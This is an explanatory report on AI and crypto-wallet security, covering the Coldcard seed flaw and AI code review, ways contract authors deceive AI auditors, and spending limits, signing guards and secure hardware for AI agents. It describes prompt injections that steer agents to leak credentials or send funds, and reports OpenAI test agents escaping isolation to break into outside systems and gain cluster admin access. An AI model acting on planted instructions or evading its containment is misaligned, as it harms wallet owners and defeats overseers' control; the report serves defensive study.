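The latest count of stolen bitcoin, reported on 24 November, is 1,778.84 from more than 8,600 addresses. CoinLab's *Coinkite Publishes Coldcard Postmortem* (2026) attributes the count to Galaxy Research, and BTC-ECHO's *Bitcoin Hack bei Coldcard* values the bitcoin at about $114 million. The figures from early August totaled slightly more, about 1,816 bitcoin. Galaxy identified the thefts mainly from transaction patterns, such as fees and the age of the coins, and in August it had already removed some addresses included by mistake. Nobody has recomputed the key of every robbed address to confirm that a Coldcard created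 it.

Coinkite released corrected firmware on 31 July, but an existing seed can't be repaired by updating the device or by importing the same seed phrase into another company's wallet. The owner has to create a new seed and move the money. Owners who had rolled dice when they created the seed and typed in the results were safe all along. Each fair roll adds log<sub>2</sub> 6, or about 2.6 bits, so the 50 rolls that Coinkite recommends supply about 129 bits without any help from the device.

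### What the AI reviews did and didn't find

A few weeks before the thefts, Coinkite had one of the best available AI models review its code for security problems. It found neither the key-generation flaw nor anything else serious. Afterwards the company tried again with Kimi K3, Claude Fable and Codex 5.6, and all three also missed the flaw, according to Coinkite's *Adding to the Public Record on Our Ongoing Investigation*.

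Other people had more success. Bitcoin Optech (2026), a technical newsletter, reports that several developers immediately reproduced the attack with help from leading AI models. A Reddit user claimed that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, traced the problem to the random-number code in about eight minutes when simply asked to check for vulnerabilities. The same user said that GLM-5.2, running offline, took about 20 minutes.

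These reports conflict less than they seem to. The developers already knew that the wallet's seeds were weak and roughly why, so they were asking for help with a known bug, which is much easier than finding one, as models' results with hints on EVMbench showed. The Reddit user's request contained no hint, but WuBlockchain points out that the code might have contained one. The user didn't say exactly which version the models read, and a copy downloaded after 31 July could have included the fix. The user also didn't publish full logs or proof that GLM-5.2 was offline.

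Chance could account for the rest. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a model has a 20 per cent chance of finding the flaw in any one run, and that the runs are independent. Coinkite's four reviews would then all fail with probability 0.8<sup>4</sup>, or 41 per cent. If ten users each tried once, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or 89 per cent, and those who succeeded would be the most likely to post about it. A few failures and a few successes can therefore come from equally capable models.

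The models may also have missed the flaw because they weren't given all the relevant code. libNgU and MicroPython are submodules, separate projects whose code the Coldcard's build brings in. The usual command for downloading a project's code leaves submodules out unless the user asks for them, and a model without MicroPython's files couldn't have found the software generator. Coinkite didn't say in its summer statements which files or instructions its models received. But it knew where the bug was when it ran the later tests, so it had good reason to supply the right files. If it did, something else must explain why Kimi K3, Claude Fable and Codex 5.6 failed.

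AI review most likely missed the flaw because it lay in how several components interact. Each piece of code looks reasonable by itself. A developer who has written a hardware generator might switch off MicroPython's, a library might require a hardware generator, and MicroPython might offer a software one for games or timing. The error appears only when a reviewer works out what the compiler does with a zero and which of several functions the linker will choose. A model that summarises one file at a time, or accepts a comment such as "We have our own version of this code" without checking it, will miss the error.

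This explanation also applies to the human reviewers, who had five years and included paid auditors. According to Coinkite's post-mortem of 23 November, quoted by BTC-ECHO, reviewers had answered a related question in every review instead of the decisive one. Anyone who looked for the intended hardware code found it, because it was in the firmware and the device even used it for less important tasks. Block and other researchers identified the cause within a day of hearing about the thefts, because they now had a reason to trace the seed back to its source.

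Statistical tests of the seeds wouldn't have helped, since a decent software generator produces output that looks random. A better test would have been to replace the hardware generator's output with a fixed value and check whether the wallet's seeds changed. They wouldn't have, which would have shown that the hardware played no part in generating them. Coinkite has since added a simpler check to the build, which inspects the compiled components and fails unless `rng_get` comes from the Coldcard's hardware code.

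Neither check needs AI to run, though an AI agent could have written either one if asked to prove where the seed came from. That request is more useful than "find vulnerabilities" because the answer has to include the whole path from the hardware to the seed, and a person can check it. Coinkite now advises other teams to test AI reviewers on the boundaries between submodules and on the build process. It had the security firm Keylabs examine its own fix in the compiled firmware as well as the source code, and Keylabs confirmed the repair in the four versions it examined.

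### Did the thieves use AI?

Coinkite's first technical account said the company had to assume that someone had used AI to review its public code and found the flaw. The post-mortem, however, calls discovery with AI a plausible hypothesis rather than an attribution, and notes that the first thefts came two days after the release of Kimi K3 on 27 July, according to BTC-ECHO. CoinLab reports that the post-mortem offers no evidence that the thieves used AI and says nobody knows who they were or how they found the bug.

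The timing is weak evidence that the thieves used AI to find the flaw. Two days would be very little time to find it, write the search program, compute the candidates and prepare more than a thousand withdrawals. Kimi K3 also missed the flaw when Coinkite tried it, though a different prompt might have worked. The thieves clearly used automated tools, because every transaction in the main part of the first wave paid the same fee rate, but an ordinary script can do that. The code had been public for five years, so a patient person could have found the mistake at any time.

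AI may have played a larger part in the later waves. Once Coinkite and Block had published the cause, a thief needed only to reproduce the attack, and Bitcoin Optech's report suggests that AI models made this quick. Galaxy found that the third wave was organised quite differently from the first two, which could mean that a second group had copied the method or that the original thieves had changed their tools. Either way, owners should assume they have hours rather than weeks to move their money after the details of such a flaw become public.

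### Two successes with cryptographic code

AI models can help find bugs in cryptographic software, even though AI review missed the Coldcard flaw. An agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 helped find the Orchard bug in Zcash, which human specialists had missed for four years, almost as long as reviewers missed the Coldcard flaw. But one discovery doesn't show how many similar bugs the same agent would overlook, and people rarely announce searches that find nothing.

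The security firm Trail of Bits used AI differently in its audit of Miden, a blockchain system based on zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the data behind it. The firm's AI agents built analysis tools and wrote machine-checked proofs. This work is easier to trust than a model's assessment that some code looks safe, because a proof checker rejects faulty proofs and the auditors can rerun the tools after every change.

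Even if someone had correctly proved that the Coldcard's hardware code returned unpredictable numbers, the seeds would still have been weak. To rule out this flaw, a proof would have had to cover the finished firmware and show that every new seed depended on that hardware.

### AI-found weaknesses in cryptography itself

The Coldcard thieves guessed keys that a faulty program had made predictable. They didn't break any of bitcoin's cryptography, and a new seed solves the problem. A weakness in the signature method would be worse, because it could let an attacker compute a private key from public information, however random the seed was.

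AI models have begun to find weaknesses of this more fundamental kind. *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results* (Green, 2026) discusses two attacks that Claude Mythos found and Anthropic published in July. They are against HAWK, a signature scheme, and a version of the AES cipher with fewer rounds of scrambling than the full cipher. Neither threatens bitcoin payments, which use other signature schemes.

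In early December 2026, officials and AI companies disclosed that there were further discoveries, this time about cryptography now in use. The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* that US officials had urged a faster move to newer methods, though they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said the weaknesses they had found posed no immediate threat to the public and that they had restricted access to the findings.

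The details are unpublished, so outsiders can't tell whether the discoveries affect the elliptic-curve signatures that protect bitcoin and ether. If they do, creating a new seed on the same network won't help, because the new keys would rely on the same mathematics. The network would have to adopt another signature method, and owners would then need to move their assets to addresses that use it.

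## Can an AI auditor be deliberately misled?

Unlike the Coldcard's developers, who weren't trying to hide their mistake, a smart contract's developer may hide a flaw on purpose, for instance a function that lets them take investors' deposits later. *The Deception Delta* (Schefold, 2026) tested 22 language models on contracts whose owner could drain all the deposits. The models detected the drain in 41 per cent of reviews when it was undisguised and in 21 per cent when it was disguised.

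Deceptive contracts already exist, though the known ones target people. Schefold cites a study that found 690 Ethereum "honeypots", contracts that look easy to rob but trap the money of anyone who tries.

### How an author can mislead a model

A dishonest author can try to mislead an AI auditor by giving a dangerous function a harmless name, or by adding a comment claiming that a security firm has approved it. A compiler ignores comments and attaches no meaning to function names, but a language model reads both, which usually helps it because honest names and comments explain what the code is for. The author can also hide instructions to the model in the code or its documentation, using prompt injection to obtain a favourable verdict rather than a payment.

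An attacker can also rewrite a program so that it looks different but does the same thing. They might spread the code for a theft over several ordinary-looking functions or surround it with distracting code. *Trust Me, I Know This Function* describes a related weakness, in which models recognise a familiar programming pattern and overlook a small but important departure from it.

False information can also come from outside the contract. *SoK* (Romandini, Mazzocca and colleagues, 2025) describes blockchain agents that retrieve outside knowledge to improve their answers. An auditing agent might read the project's website, an earlier audit or another tool's output. A contract's safety often depends on outside facts, such as who controls an oracle, and the agent can't verify claims about them from the code alone.

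### Names that gave away the answer

Susan, Arusoaie and Lucanu (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-Based Static Analysis for Secure Smart Contract Development*, measured how much models rely on names. They tested 15 models on 176 Solidity contracts, arranged in almost identical pairs in which one contract had a bug and the other lacked it. File or function names in the original collection often named the bug, so the researchers made a second version with neutral names. A price limit excluded flagship models such as Claude Opus 4.5.

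The researchers also tried a prompt telling the models to work step by step, and gave them reports from Slither, a conventional analyser. The averages below are calculated from the paper's counts and cover 18 set-ups, because three models ran both locally and online.

| Names and help given to the model | Bugs found | False alarms on the sound contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Original names | 52% | 29% |
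| Neutral names | 31% | 23% |
| Neutral names, step-by-step prompt | 23% | 16% |
| Neutral names, Slither report | 38% | 24% |
| Neutral names, Slither report and step-by-step prompt | 29% | 14% |

Every model found fewer bugs once the names were neutral. False alarms fell too, probably because the original names had pointed to the bug even in contracts that didn't contain it. With neutral names, the models reported the bug in 31 per cent of the faulty contracts and 23 per cent of the sound ones, so they could barely tell the two apart.

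This bias is accidental, since the names were labels for a test collection and nobody chose them to deceive a model. Real developers don't label their bugs, so the fall from 52 to 31 per cent partly reflects the loss of an unfair hint. The effect also varies by type of bug. *When ChatGPT Meets Smart Contract Vulnerability Detection* (2023) renamed everything in a set of contracts, and GPT's results got worse for four of nine types but held steady or improved slightly for the other five.

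The models also relied heavily on Slither's report. When given the report, one version of Qwen3 produced about four and a half times as many findings that matched Slither's as it did without it. DeepSeek R1 produced almost four times as many, even though it was instructed to try to disprove them. Susan and colleagues conclude that models tend to repeat the report instead of questioning it.

That worry is fair, but some of the agreement was useful. Models with the report found more bugs, and with the step-by-step prompt they also raised slightly fewer false alarms. The researchers never supplied a false report, so the test doesn't show whether a model would have rejected one. It also doesn't show whether the models were better than Slither, because the researchers didn't score Slither alone.

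### Contracts written to deceive

Schefold, who works for a German state police force, tested whether smart contracts can be written to mislead AI models. The models received only the compiled code, because investigators often encounter contracts whose source code is unpublished. Schefold wrote nine contracts with disguised drains, two with undisguised drains for comparison, and two harmless ones. Each model reviewed each contract 30 times, using six prompts.

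| Disguise | Contracts | Drain detected |
|---|---|---|
| None, descriptive text left in | 1 | 49.8% |
| None, descriptive text removed | 1 | 32.1% |
| Misleading text | 2 | 37.7% |
| Instructions to the model | 2 | 29.3% |
| Misleading structure | 5 | 11.1% |

The figure for misleading text overstates how well the models did. One contract contained a fake audit that presented the drain as ordinary accounting. The models described the drain in 49 per cent of reviews, but in most of those they accepted the fake audit's explanation and called the drain harmless. Only about 18 per cent of all reviews gave a correct warning. An investigator might find a review that calls the drain harmless more reassuring than one that never mentions it.

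The fake audit also backfired with the strongest models, which gave far more correct warnings about this contract than about a similar one without the audit, apparently because the text drew their attention to the mechanism. Claude Opus did best overall and detected about three quarters of the disguised drains. That may understate its ability relative to other models, because Schefold had used Opus to help write the contracts and revised the designs when Opus detected the drains.

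The embedded instructions seem to have worked partly by distracting the model. In 45 per cent of the reviews that missed the drain in those two contracts, the model quoted the planted text or identified it as a manipulation attempt.

Telling the models to ignore embedded instructions was a poor defence, changing average detection by at most 1.2 percentage points. Giving them the source code raised detection from 42 to 98 per cent in a smaller test with eight models and eight contracts, and the models found the drain behind the fake audit every time. The results therefore apply mainly to contracts whose source is secret.

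Schefold's sample of contracts was also small. With only two undisguised drains for comparison, the gap was no longer statistically significant once the analysis allowed for some contracts being harder than others. The models date from early 2026, and newer ones may do better.

An earlier experiment did fool a model that had the source code. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Make a Feint to the East While Attacking in the West*, added decoy code to programs to distract a model from the real bug. In one contract, GitHub Copilot first reported seven problems, including the most serious, which let others profit by getting their transactions in first. After the researchers added the decoy, it listed ten other issues and missed that one. This was a single contract, and a model's answers can change between runs, but the method also worked in larger tests on models of the time, with a success rate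 of up to 96 per cent on CodeLlama. A simpler method, giving the faulty functions harmless names, failed against most of those models.

### Do false comments fool models that can see the code?

Tests on ordinary software have given conflicting results. Thornton (2026), in *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, added false assurances to 100 faulty programs in Python, JavaScript and Java. Detection rates for eight models changed by between −5 and +4 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Wu and Nita-Rotaru (2026), in *ALIBI*, studied an attacker who revised the code's comments in response to the detector's answers. The attack succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against four detectors for C and C++ code.

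The chance to revise probably explains much of the difference, since Thornton's comments were fixed in advance. The models differed too, as Thornton's included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, while the detectors in the other study used small or older ones. The bugs that Wu and Nita-Rotaru studied also often depended on code elsewhere in the project, so the detector couldn't easily check false claims about that code. The same problem arises when auditing contracts that rely on other contracts and price feeds.

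Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* found that false, reassuring comments were best at misleading AI auditors when they made up a tiny share of the file, though the effect varied between models.

### Poisoned knowledge

An attacker could also corrupt the information an AI auditor relies on. A model learns about bugs from its training data, and some auditing tools look up past cases. If someone planted reports that described a dangerous pattern as safe, a model that learned from them might approve contracts containing that pattern.

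Public audit reports are an obvious source of such knowledge. In *On the Shoulders of Giants*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract 7,711 findings from reports published by Code4rena, the audit-contest platform. They checked each finding against the original report and discarded those that shared too few words with it. This catches errors the model introduces, but not false claims in the original report. Code4rena's judges review findings before publication, which should make its reports harder to poison than an open forum. OpenZeppelin's objections to four of EVMbench's bugs suggest that mistakes can still get through.

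An attacker may not need to alter an AI auditor's library of past bugs to change what the auditor retrieves from it. One detector that Wu and Nita-Rotaru tested looked up similar past bugs before judging new code. In half of the successful attacks on it, a false comment in the new code changed the search results, so the detector no longer retrieved the case that had led it to the right answer.

None of these studies reports a real case of poisoned training data or reports in contract auditing, but none was designed to find one. A model trained on bad data might also show no sign of it until its input contained the pattern the attacker had targeted.

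### What the remedies cost

Removing comments and neutralising names takes away an attacker's easiest ways to mislead an AI auditor, but it also removes honest explanations. In Thornton's tests, weaker models found fewer bugs once the comments were gone. The loss could be worse for a contract whose code works but breaks its own business rules, because the comments may be the only place those rules appear.

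A better approach is to review the code twice, once with the comments and once without, and investigate any difference. Wu and Nita-Rotaru found that a separate comment-free review helped much more than telling the detector to distrust comments. Filtering out claims that the detector couldn't verify from the code helped most. Both methods need extra calls to a model, and the filter is a model that can make mistakes.

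Analysing compiled code also removes comments and most names, and it suits conventional tools. *Following Devils' Footprint* (2025) tested a detector of price-manipulation attacks on 20 cases with disguised names and data flow, and the detector caught all 20. *Insecurity Through Obscurity* (2025) reports that tools like Mythril still found the bugs in 65 faulty contracts after similar changes, though the changes caused some new warnings. Neither test covered changes to the order in which a program runs its steps, which can be harder to untangle.

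For language models, the same remedy can do more harm than good, as the fall from 98 to 42 per cent in Schefold's smaller test shows. It makes more sense to give the model the source code and separately check that it compiles to the contract on the blockchain, because an author could otherwise show the auditor one program and deploy another.

Combining different tools helps when a trick that fools one doesn't fool the other. In Thornton's study, the best defence was to give the models a static analyser's findings to check. Detection reached 96.9 per cent, and the models found 47 per cent of the bugs they had missed before. But the test favoured this defence, because Thornton included only bugs that static tools could detect. Slither and Mythril found none of Schefold's drains, in which every step was a legitimate operation. Schefold suggests tools that trace whether a privileged account can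 take the deposits, but didn't test any.

### Proof, silence and agreement

A working exploit is the strongest protection against false claims about a contract. *Prompt to Pwn* (2025) had models write exploits and ran them in Foundry, a toolkit for testing Solidity contracts. Like EVMbench's exploit mode, this kind of test checks who ends up with the money. If an outsider starts with nothing and ends with the deposits, the contract is unsafe regardless of any comment or fake audit, and regardless of whether the model that wrote the exploit understood the code.

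Someone still has to check that the test uses the real contract and doesn't give the attacker powers that a real one would lack. Requiring a proof for every finding can also exclude real bugs, because a model may recognise a bug that it can't exploit, as Peng and colleagues' agents often did. Unproved findings should therefore go to a person instead of being thrown away.

A review that finds nothing has no such test behind it, and a dishonest author will have worked to make the model miss the problem. Suppose that one in five contracts of some kind hides a drain. Schefold's models detected 21 per cent of disguised drains and raised false alarms in 6.8 per cent of reviews of a similar but harmless contract. At those rates, the chance that a contract with a clean review hides a drain is

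(0.2 × 0.79) ÷ (0.2 × 0.79 + 0.8 × 0.932) ≈ 0.17.

The review has reduced the risk only from 20 to about 17 per cent. A better model with access to the source code would reduce it further, but an author who can use the same model can keep revising the contract until it passes the review.

Using more models helps less than one might expect. If five reviews each had an independent 21 per cent chance of detecting a drain, all five would miss it 31 per cent of the time. But the models tended to fail on the same contracts. They detected the best-hidden drain in only 2.3 per cent of reviews, a rate at which five reviews would all miss it 89 per cent of the time. Models learn from much of the same public code and text, so a disguise that works on one is likely to work on others, as Li and colleagues' decoys often did. Five clean reports from similar models may therefore be little better than one,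 but a test that runs the contract can still expose the drain when all five models are misled by the same comment.

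## Which limits still hold when the AI is wrong or deceived?

A limit still holds against a deceived AI agent if something other than the agent enforces it. Freysa's only rule against paying out was a sentence in its prompt, and a contestant talked it out of that rule. If the signing service had refused to send more than $100, the contestant would have won $100 with the same message. Such limits can cap the loss from a bad decision, but they don't make the agent's decisions better.

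### Treating the model as untrusted

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, argues that developers should treat the model inside an agent as an operating system treats an ordinary program. Because any program may misbehave, the operating system checks its requests for files and connections. The checks apply whether a forbidden request results from prompt injection, a plain error or a goal the model shouldn't have, so the approach covers both Lobstar Wilde's accidental gift and the theft from Grok's wallet.

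A program called a reference monitor compares each request with a written policy, then permits or refuses it. The monitor must be hard to tamper with, and every request must pass through it, a requirement known as complete mediation. For a wallet, the monitor naturally belongs in the signing service or the wallet's own smart contract, because no payment happens without them. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) likewise recommends putting hard limits as close to the wallet as possible.

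*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* also recommends that agents separate instructions from data, but predicts that persistent attackers will get past any separation that depends on the model. It therefore adds least privilege (giving the agent only the permissions its task needs) and information flow control (labeling data by its source and restricting where it can go). For example, an address that arrived in an email could carry a label that blocks payments to it until it is confirmed against a trusted list. Labels are hard to keep useful, however, because a model mixes everything it reads. The only safe assumption is that its output carries the labels of all its inputs, so labels accumulate and soon everything has all of them.

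The researchers support their position with eleven real attacks on agents. In one, Anthropic's Claude Code needed human approval for many commands that could send data out, but not for `ping`, which tests a connection. Hidden instructions in a code file made the agent read secret credentials and ping an address containing them, which leaked the secrets through the address lookup. The researchers show which principle each system broke, but identifying a broken principle after an attack is easier than writing a policy in advance that would have covered `ping`.

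### What strict limits cost

One objection is that strict limits make an agent much less useful. An agent that may only pay three known suppliers up to $500 each does little that a simple script couldn't do. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* concedes part of this. Agents often need to follow instructions they find while working, such as the documentation of an unfamiliar service. Some rules, such as "do not share sensitive data", also depend on context, and nobody has a reliable way to turn them into exact policies.

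The objection is weaker for payments than for most other work. A simple payment has a recipient, an asset and an amount, and software can check all three against a rule. Deciding whether the invoice is genuine still takes judgement, but the owner can leave that to the agent if they can afford the worst loss the limits allow. Limits reduce the usefulness of trading agents more, because much of their value comes from dealing with tokens and contracts that nobody has listed in advance.

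Others object that a capable agent will break out of its limits. During internal tests at OpenAI, with some of the models' safeguards switched off, agents in separate isolated environments used a shared software-download service to communicate with each other and reach the internet. With no outside attacker directing them, they broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. The researchers blame incomplete mediation, because the shared service could make connections that the agents could not.

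That diagnosis is convincing, but the incident also shows how hard it is to find every route. For a wallet, a route could be any other program that can reach the signing service, like the container the Binance attackers started. A small signing service with one entry point should still be easier to defend than a general-purpose download service.

### Keys outside the model's reach

The most basic limit is to keep the private key in software separate from the model, as ElizaOS does. Coinbase's *Introducing Agentic Wallets* describes wallets whose keys stay in the company's infrastructure, away from the model and its prompt. Circle splits the key of each agent wallet into two MPC shares and exposes neither to the agent.

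Hiding the key doesn't prevent its misuse. *Coinbase AgentKit Prompt Injection* (2026), by the pseudonymous researcher x402warden, describes how one line of text made an agent built with Coinbase's developer tools send test ether to an attacker's address, although its key was never exposed.

### Allowlists

An allowlist of approved addresses would have stopped the theft from Grok's wallet. It also stops payments to lookalike addresses, unless someone has put the wrong address on the list. The agent therefore shouldn't be able to edit the list.

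Allowlists are weaker for contracts than for people. A supplier can only receive money, whereas a contract may have many functions, and its administrator may be able to replace its code after the owner has approved it. On Ethereum, an owner can also call a token's contract to approve a "spender", an address that may take tokens later. According to Circle, its contract allowlist checks which contract the agent calls but not which spender it approves. If the list includes a token's contract, the agent can let anyone spend that token unless the owner has added a separate rule about recipients.

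### Caps per payment and per day

A cap on each payment can be combined with an allowlist. One example in Coinbase's *CDP Wallet Policies* allows payments of up to 1 ether to anyone and up to 2 ether to listed addresses. This would limit the loss from a misplaced decimal point, but a thief who controls the agent could repeat the payment. By sending 1 ether in each Ethereum block, roughly every 12 seconds, the thief could take about 300 ether an hour. Owners therefore also need a cap on the total paid over a period.

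Circle lets wallet owners cap spending per payment, day, week and month. If an owner sets no caps, the wallet can move only 100 USDC (Circle's dollar token) a month. This default is sensible because many people never change settings. Coinbase offers caps per payment and per session, but Binance's Agent OS has no built-in loss limit.

Circle's caps also count a new approval at its full amount. Otherwise an agent could approve a large sum without exceeding the cap, and a thief could collect it later. But the caps cover only USDC and EURC, Circle's euro token, and they don't cancel earlier approvals, which a spender can use without going through Circle.

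A cap on amounts can't block a dangerous signature that contains no amount, such as the EIP-7702 authorisations used against Binance. The signing service should refuse any type of signature that the agent doesn't need.

### Session keys

A session key is a temporary key with narrow rights over a wallet that is itself a smart contract. Algithami explains that standards such as ERC-4337 make this possible on Ethereum by separating the right to authorise a transaction from ownership of the main key. The owner might record in the wallet that a session key can trade up to $200 a day on one exchange until Friday. Whenever that key signs a request, the wallet checks these terms and rejects anything outside them.

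The main key can stay offline, and if the session key leaks, the owner can cancel it without moving the assets. The contract enforces the session key's terms, so a thief who takes over the agent's computer still can't exceed them. The protection fails if the contract has a bug or the terms are too generous. Cancelling the session key doesn't cancel token approvals made with it, because the token's contract stores those separately.

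Some agent wallets limit how much an agent can spend or how long it has access. The wallet company Cobo uses "pacts", which set spending limits that the owner can't change once the pact is active. Cobo's software checks these limits on every operation. At Circle, logging in gives the agent access for seven days. That is convenient for a long task, but someone who hijacks the agent on the first day could use that access for up to a week.

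### Multisig and MPC

Multisig and MPC wallets protect against the theft of a single key or share. They protect against a deceived agent only if at least one other signer checks the payment independently. If both shares of an MPC wallet sign automatically when the agent requests a payment, the second share adds no independent check. A better setup leaves one share with a service that signs only when the payment meets the owner's policy.

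Several human signers can be deceived together, as Bybit's were. Four Pillars, a crypto research firm, describes a similar theft from the lending service Radiant Capital. Developers checked a transaction in a simulation and on the multisig website, and it looked normal in both. But malware on a developer's machine had intercepted the data, and the hardware wallets received a command that gave the attackers ownership of the lending contracts. The wallets couldn't decode the command, so they showed the developers no useful warning.

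### Secure hardware and attacks on it

An enclave, or trusted execution environment, runs a program in encrypted memory that even the computer's operator shouldn't be able to read. Coinbase's agent wallets keep their keys in enclaves, according to The Paypers. An enclave can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of which program it has loaded, so an outsider can check that a signing service is running the expected code. But *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to AMD's version, points out that attestation doesn't prove the code is correct. If a developer typed a daily cap of $500,000 instead of $50,000, the attestation would still be valid.

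*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker can read an enclave's secrets with a device that costs less than $1,000 to build. Earlier work had put the cost at about $170,000. The device sits between a server's processor and its memory and records the traffic. The attack works because these enclaves always encrypt the same data at the same memory address in the same way. A program that computes a signature looks up values in a table, in an order that depends on a secret number. The researchers recorded the encrypted form of each entry, watched which entries the program read, and so recovered the number piece by piece.

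On an Intel server with fully updated software, they extracted its attestation key and could then forge attestations for programs running outside any enclave. They also extracted signing keys from an AMD system. Intel and AMD consider physical attacks outside the scope of enclave protection. *TEE Anchor* (2026) notes that someone has to install the device on the machine, so a guarded data centre is much safer than a stranger's server. This is a problem for blockchain projects that use enclaves because they don't want to trust whoever runs the server.

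Some attacks need no physical access. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, used only software to extract the root secret from AMD's first generation of SEV-SNP processors. An attacker who has this secret can forge attestations for any firmware version. The attack requires full control of the host computer, including its firmware, but enclaves are supposed to protect their contents even then.

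Hardware wallets have weaknesses too. In Ledger Donjon's *Bypassing Tangem Card Security with a Laser Attack*, researchers cut open a Tangem wallet card and fired a laser at its chip, making it skip the check that protects password changes. The equipment cost about $250,000, and each card took about two hours once they had found the right settings. Tangem can't fix existing cards because their firmware can't be updated.

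Donjon belongs to Ledger, one of Tangem's main competitors. According to The Hacker News (2026), Tangem replied that a thief can't tell how much money a stolen card controls, and that nobody has lost funds to a laser attack on any hardware wallet. The risk does seem small for ordinary owners. Tangem sells its cards in sets of two or three that share a key, so someone who loses one can use another to move the money to a new wallet.

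For an agent's wallet, all these attacks are harder than deceiving the agent. Secure hardware will sign a thief's payment if the policy allows it.

### Readable signing screens

On 12 May 2026, the Ethereum Foundation and a group of wallet and security companies launched a standard meant to end blind signing. *Clear Signing* (Bruikman, 2026) explains that the standard relies on descriptors, files in the ERC-7730 format that tell a wallet how to describe a transaction in ordinary language. Instead of a string of code, the signer might see that they are about to swap 1,000 USDC for at least 0.42 WETH, a token that represents ether.

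Each descriptor identifies the contract and blockchain it applies to and specifies what to display for each function. It is separate from the contract, so developers can write one for a contract already in use. But anyone can submit a descriptor, including a thief trying to make a malicious contract look harmless. A companion standard, ERC-8176, lets auditors sign a statement that a descriptor is accurate, and each wallet decides which auditors to trust.

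By 7 May, 44 services had registered 346 descriptors, according to Four Pillars. The descriptors covered some of the most popular services, but only a small fraction of the contracts in use. Developers also have to update a descriptor when its contract changes, because an outdated one can mislead the signer.

Attackers who control the computer can change what it displays even when the descriptor is right. A hardware wallet's own screen is much safer, and it could have warned Bybit's signers if it had shown that the transaction would replace the program controlling Bybit's wallet. But the screen only helps if someone reads it, so when an agent pays without human approval, it offers no protection unless another program checks the same information.

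### Proof-gated signing

A payment can pass every check and still go wrong if the ledger changes before execution. Ghosh (2026), in *Proof-Gated Signing*, calls this state drift and proposes a guard that still works when it happens. The guard controls the signing key, and an agent has to send it every proposed transaction.

The guard first simulates the transaction and records what would change, including the wallet's balances, spending approvals and ownership of any contracts. It refuses transactions that break fixed rules, such as sending money to a person who isn't on the list of approved payees. A solver then searches for any price within 0.5 per cent of the oracle's price at which the transaction would lose too much money. In Ghosh's tests, the rule was

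*L* ≤ $25 + 0.03*V*,

where *L* is the net value lost, not counting approved payments, and *V* is the value sent out, also without those payments. Total losses in a session could not exceed $5,000.

Next, the guard sets conditions for the real transaction, and the solver checks that every outcome meeting them would also satisfy the policy. The wallet's smart contract runs the transaction and tests the conditions in a single step. If any condition fails, the contract cancels the whole transaction, though the network still charges a fee.

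Suppose an agent tries to swap 10,000 USDC for ether at $2,500, and the simulation returns 3.98 ether. The guard allows a 1 per cent shortfall, so it requires at least 3.9402 ether. At worst-case prices of $1.005 for USDC and $2,487.50 for ether, the wallet would send $10,050, receive about $9,801 and lose about $249. This is less than the $326.50 loss the rule allows, so the guard signs. If someone manipulates the market before the swap executes, so that it would return only 3.5 ether, the contract cancels the swap.

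Ghosh tested the guard on 260 scripted scenarios, 140 of them harmful. The table compares it with an allowlist and with a version that simulated transactions and checked the policy but set no conditions on the final outcome.

| Defence | Attacks prevented, of 140 | Honest tasks completed, of 120 | Attackers' total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 120 | $12.18 million |
| Allowlist | 100 | 100 | $558,000 |
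| Simulation and policy check | 81 | 117 | $855,000 |
| Proof-gated signing | 131 | 117 | $42,000 |

The last two rows differ only because of 50 scenarios in which the ledger changed after the check. The simulation-only version missed all 50, and the allowlist missed 40. Under the full system, attackers gained nothing in any of them. The allowlist also blocked 20 honest tasks, which gives some idea of how much strict limits would restrict a trading agent.

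In all nine attacks that got past the guard, the agent made a series of swaps that each lost about 1.8 per cent to the attacker, which was within the rule. Only the $5,000 session budget stopped the losses, and a new session would reset it. Ordinary trading costs also count towards the budget, so it can interrupt honest work. It caused nine refusals in five sessions of 40 honest transactions each.

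Ghosh designed both the guard and the attacks, so these results show which types of attack the guard can handle, but not how often it would stop real thieves. An independent audit found a serious mistake in the first version. It counted the amount sent to a payee instead of the amount received, so an attacker could raise a token's transfer fee and collect most of the payment. Without the correction, the guard would have missed ten more of the attacks in the table.

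### What the AI agents and judges did

Ghosh also ran 20 trials in which Claude Opus 5.5 and a smaller model, Claude Haiku, operated the wallet. Each model attempted the same ten tasks once, and six contained an injected instruction or another trap. Both models ignored a forged invoice and a fake trading pool. Opus also declined to claim a fraudulent token giveaway or hand over ownership of a contract. Haiku reported trying to do both, but safety software blocked its commands before they reached the guard.

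Both models tried to deposit assets in a fake bridge recommended in the documentation they read. A real bridge takes a deposit on one blockchain and releases an equivalent asset on another, but this one passed deposits to the attacker. The guard and the allowlist both blocked the deposit.

In a scripted version of the attack, Ghosh asked another instance of Claude Opus 5.5 to judge whether each transaction matched the user's request. This judge approved all five fake-bridge deposits, whether or not it saw a simulation. The AI judge stopped 35 of 60 harmful scenarios, and the guard stopped 56.

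The simulation sometimes made the judge's decisions worse. The judge approved two of five swaps without a simulation and all five with one, when the swaps went through a pool whose owner would replace its code before the swap executed. The code was still harmless when the simulation ran. The judge had one advantage over the guard. It detected when an agent had set no minimum return for a large swap, before anyone had exploited this.

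Each agent met the fake bridge only once, so the result shows that the mistake can happen but not how often. All the models were versions of Claude, and Ghosh told the agents that they were on a test network, which may have affected their behaviour.

The guard blocked the transfer to the fake bridge because money was leaving and nothing was coming back on the same blockchain, not because it detected the fake. It would have blocked a genuine bridge for the same reason. To use a genuine bridge, the owner would have to approve it in advance, and protection against fakes would then depend on the list of approved bridges being correct.

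In these tests, a typical proof-gated signing decision took less than a fifth of a second, and the extra network fee would be about $1 at moderate prices. But the guard doesn't cover NFTs or approvals signed outside a transaction, such as the "permit" messages that phishing gangs use. It is also useless if the agent has the key and can bypass it.

### How much can a thief take?

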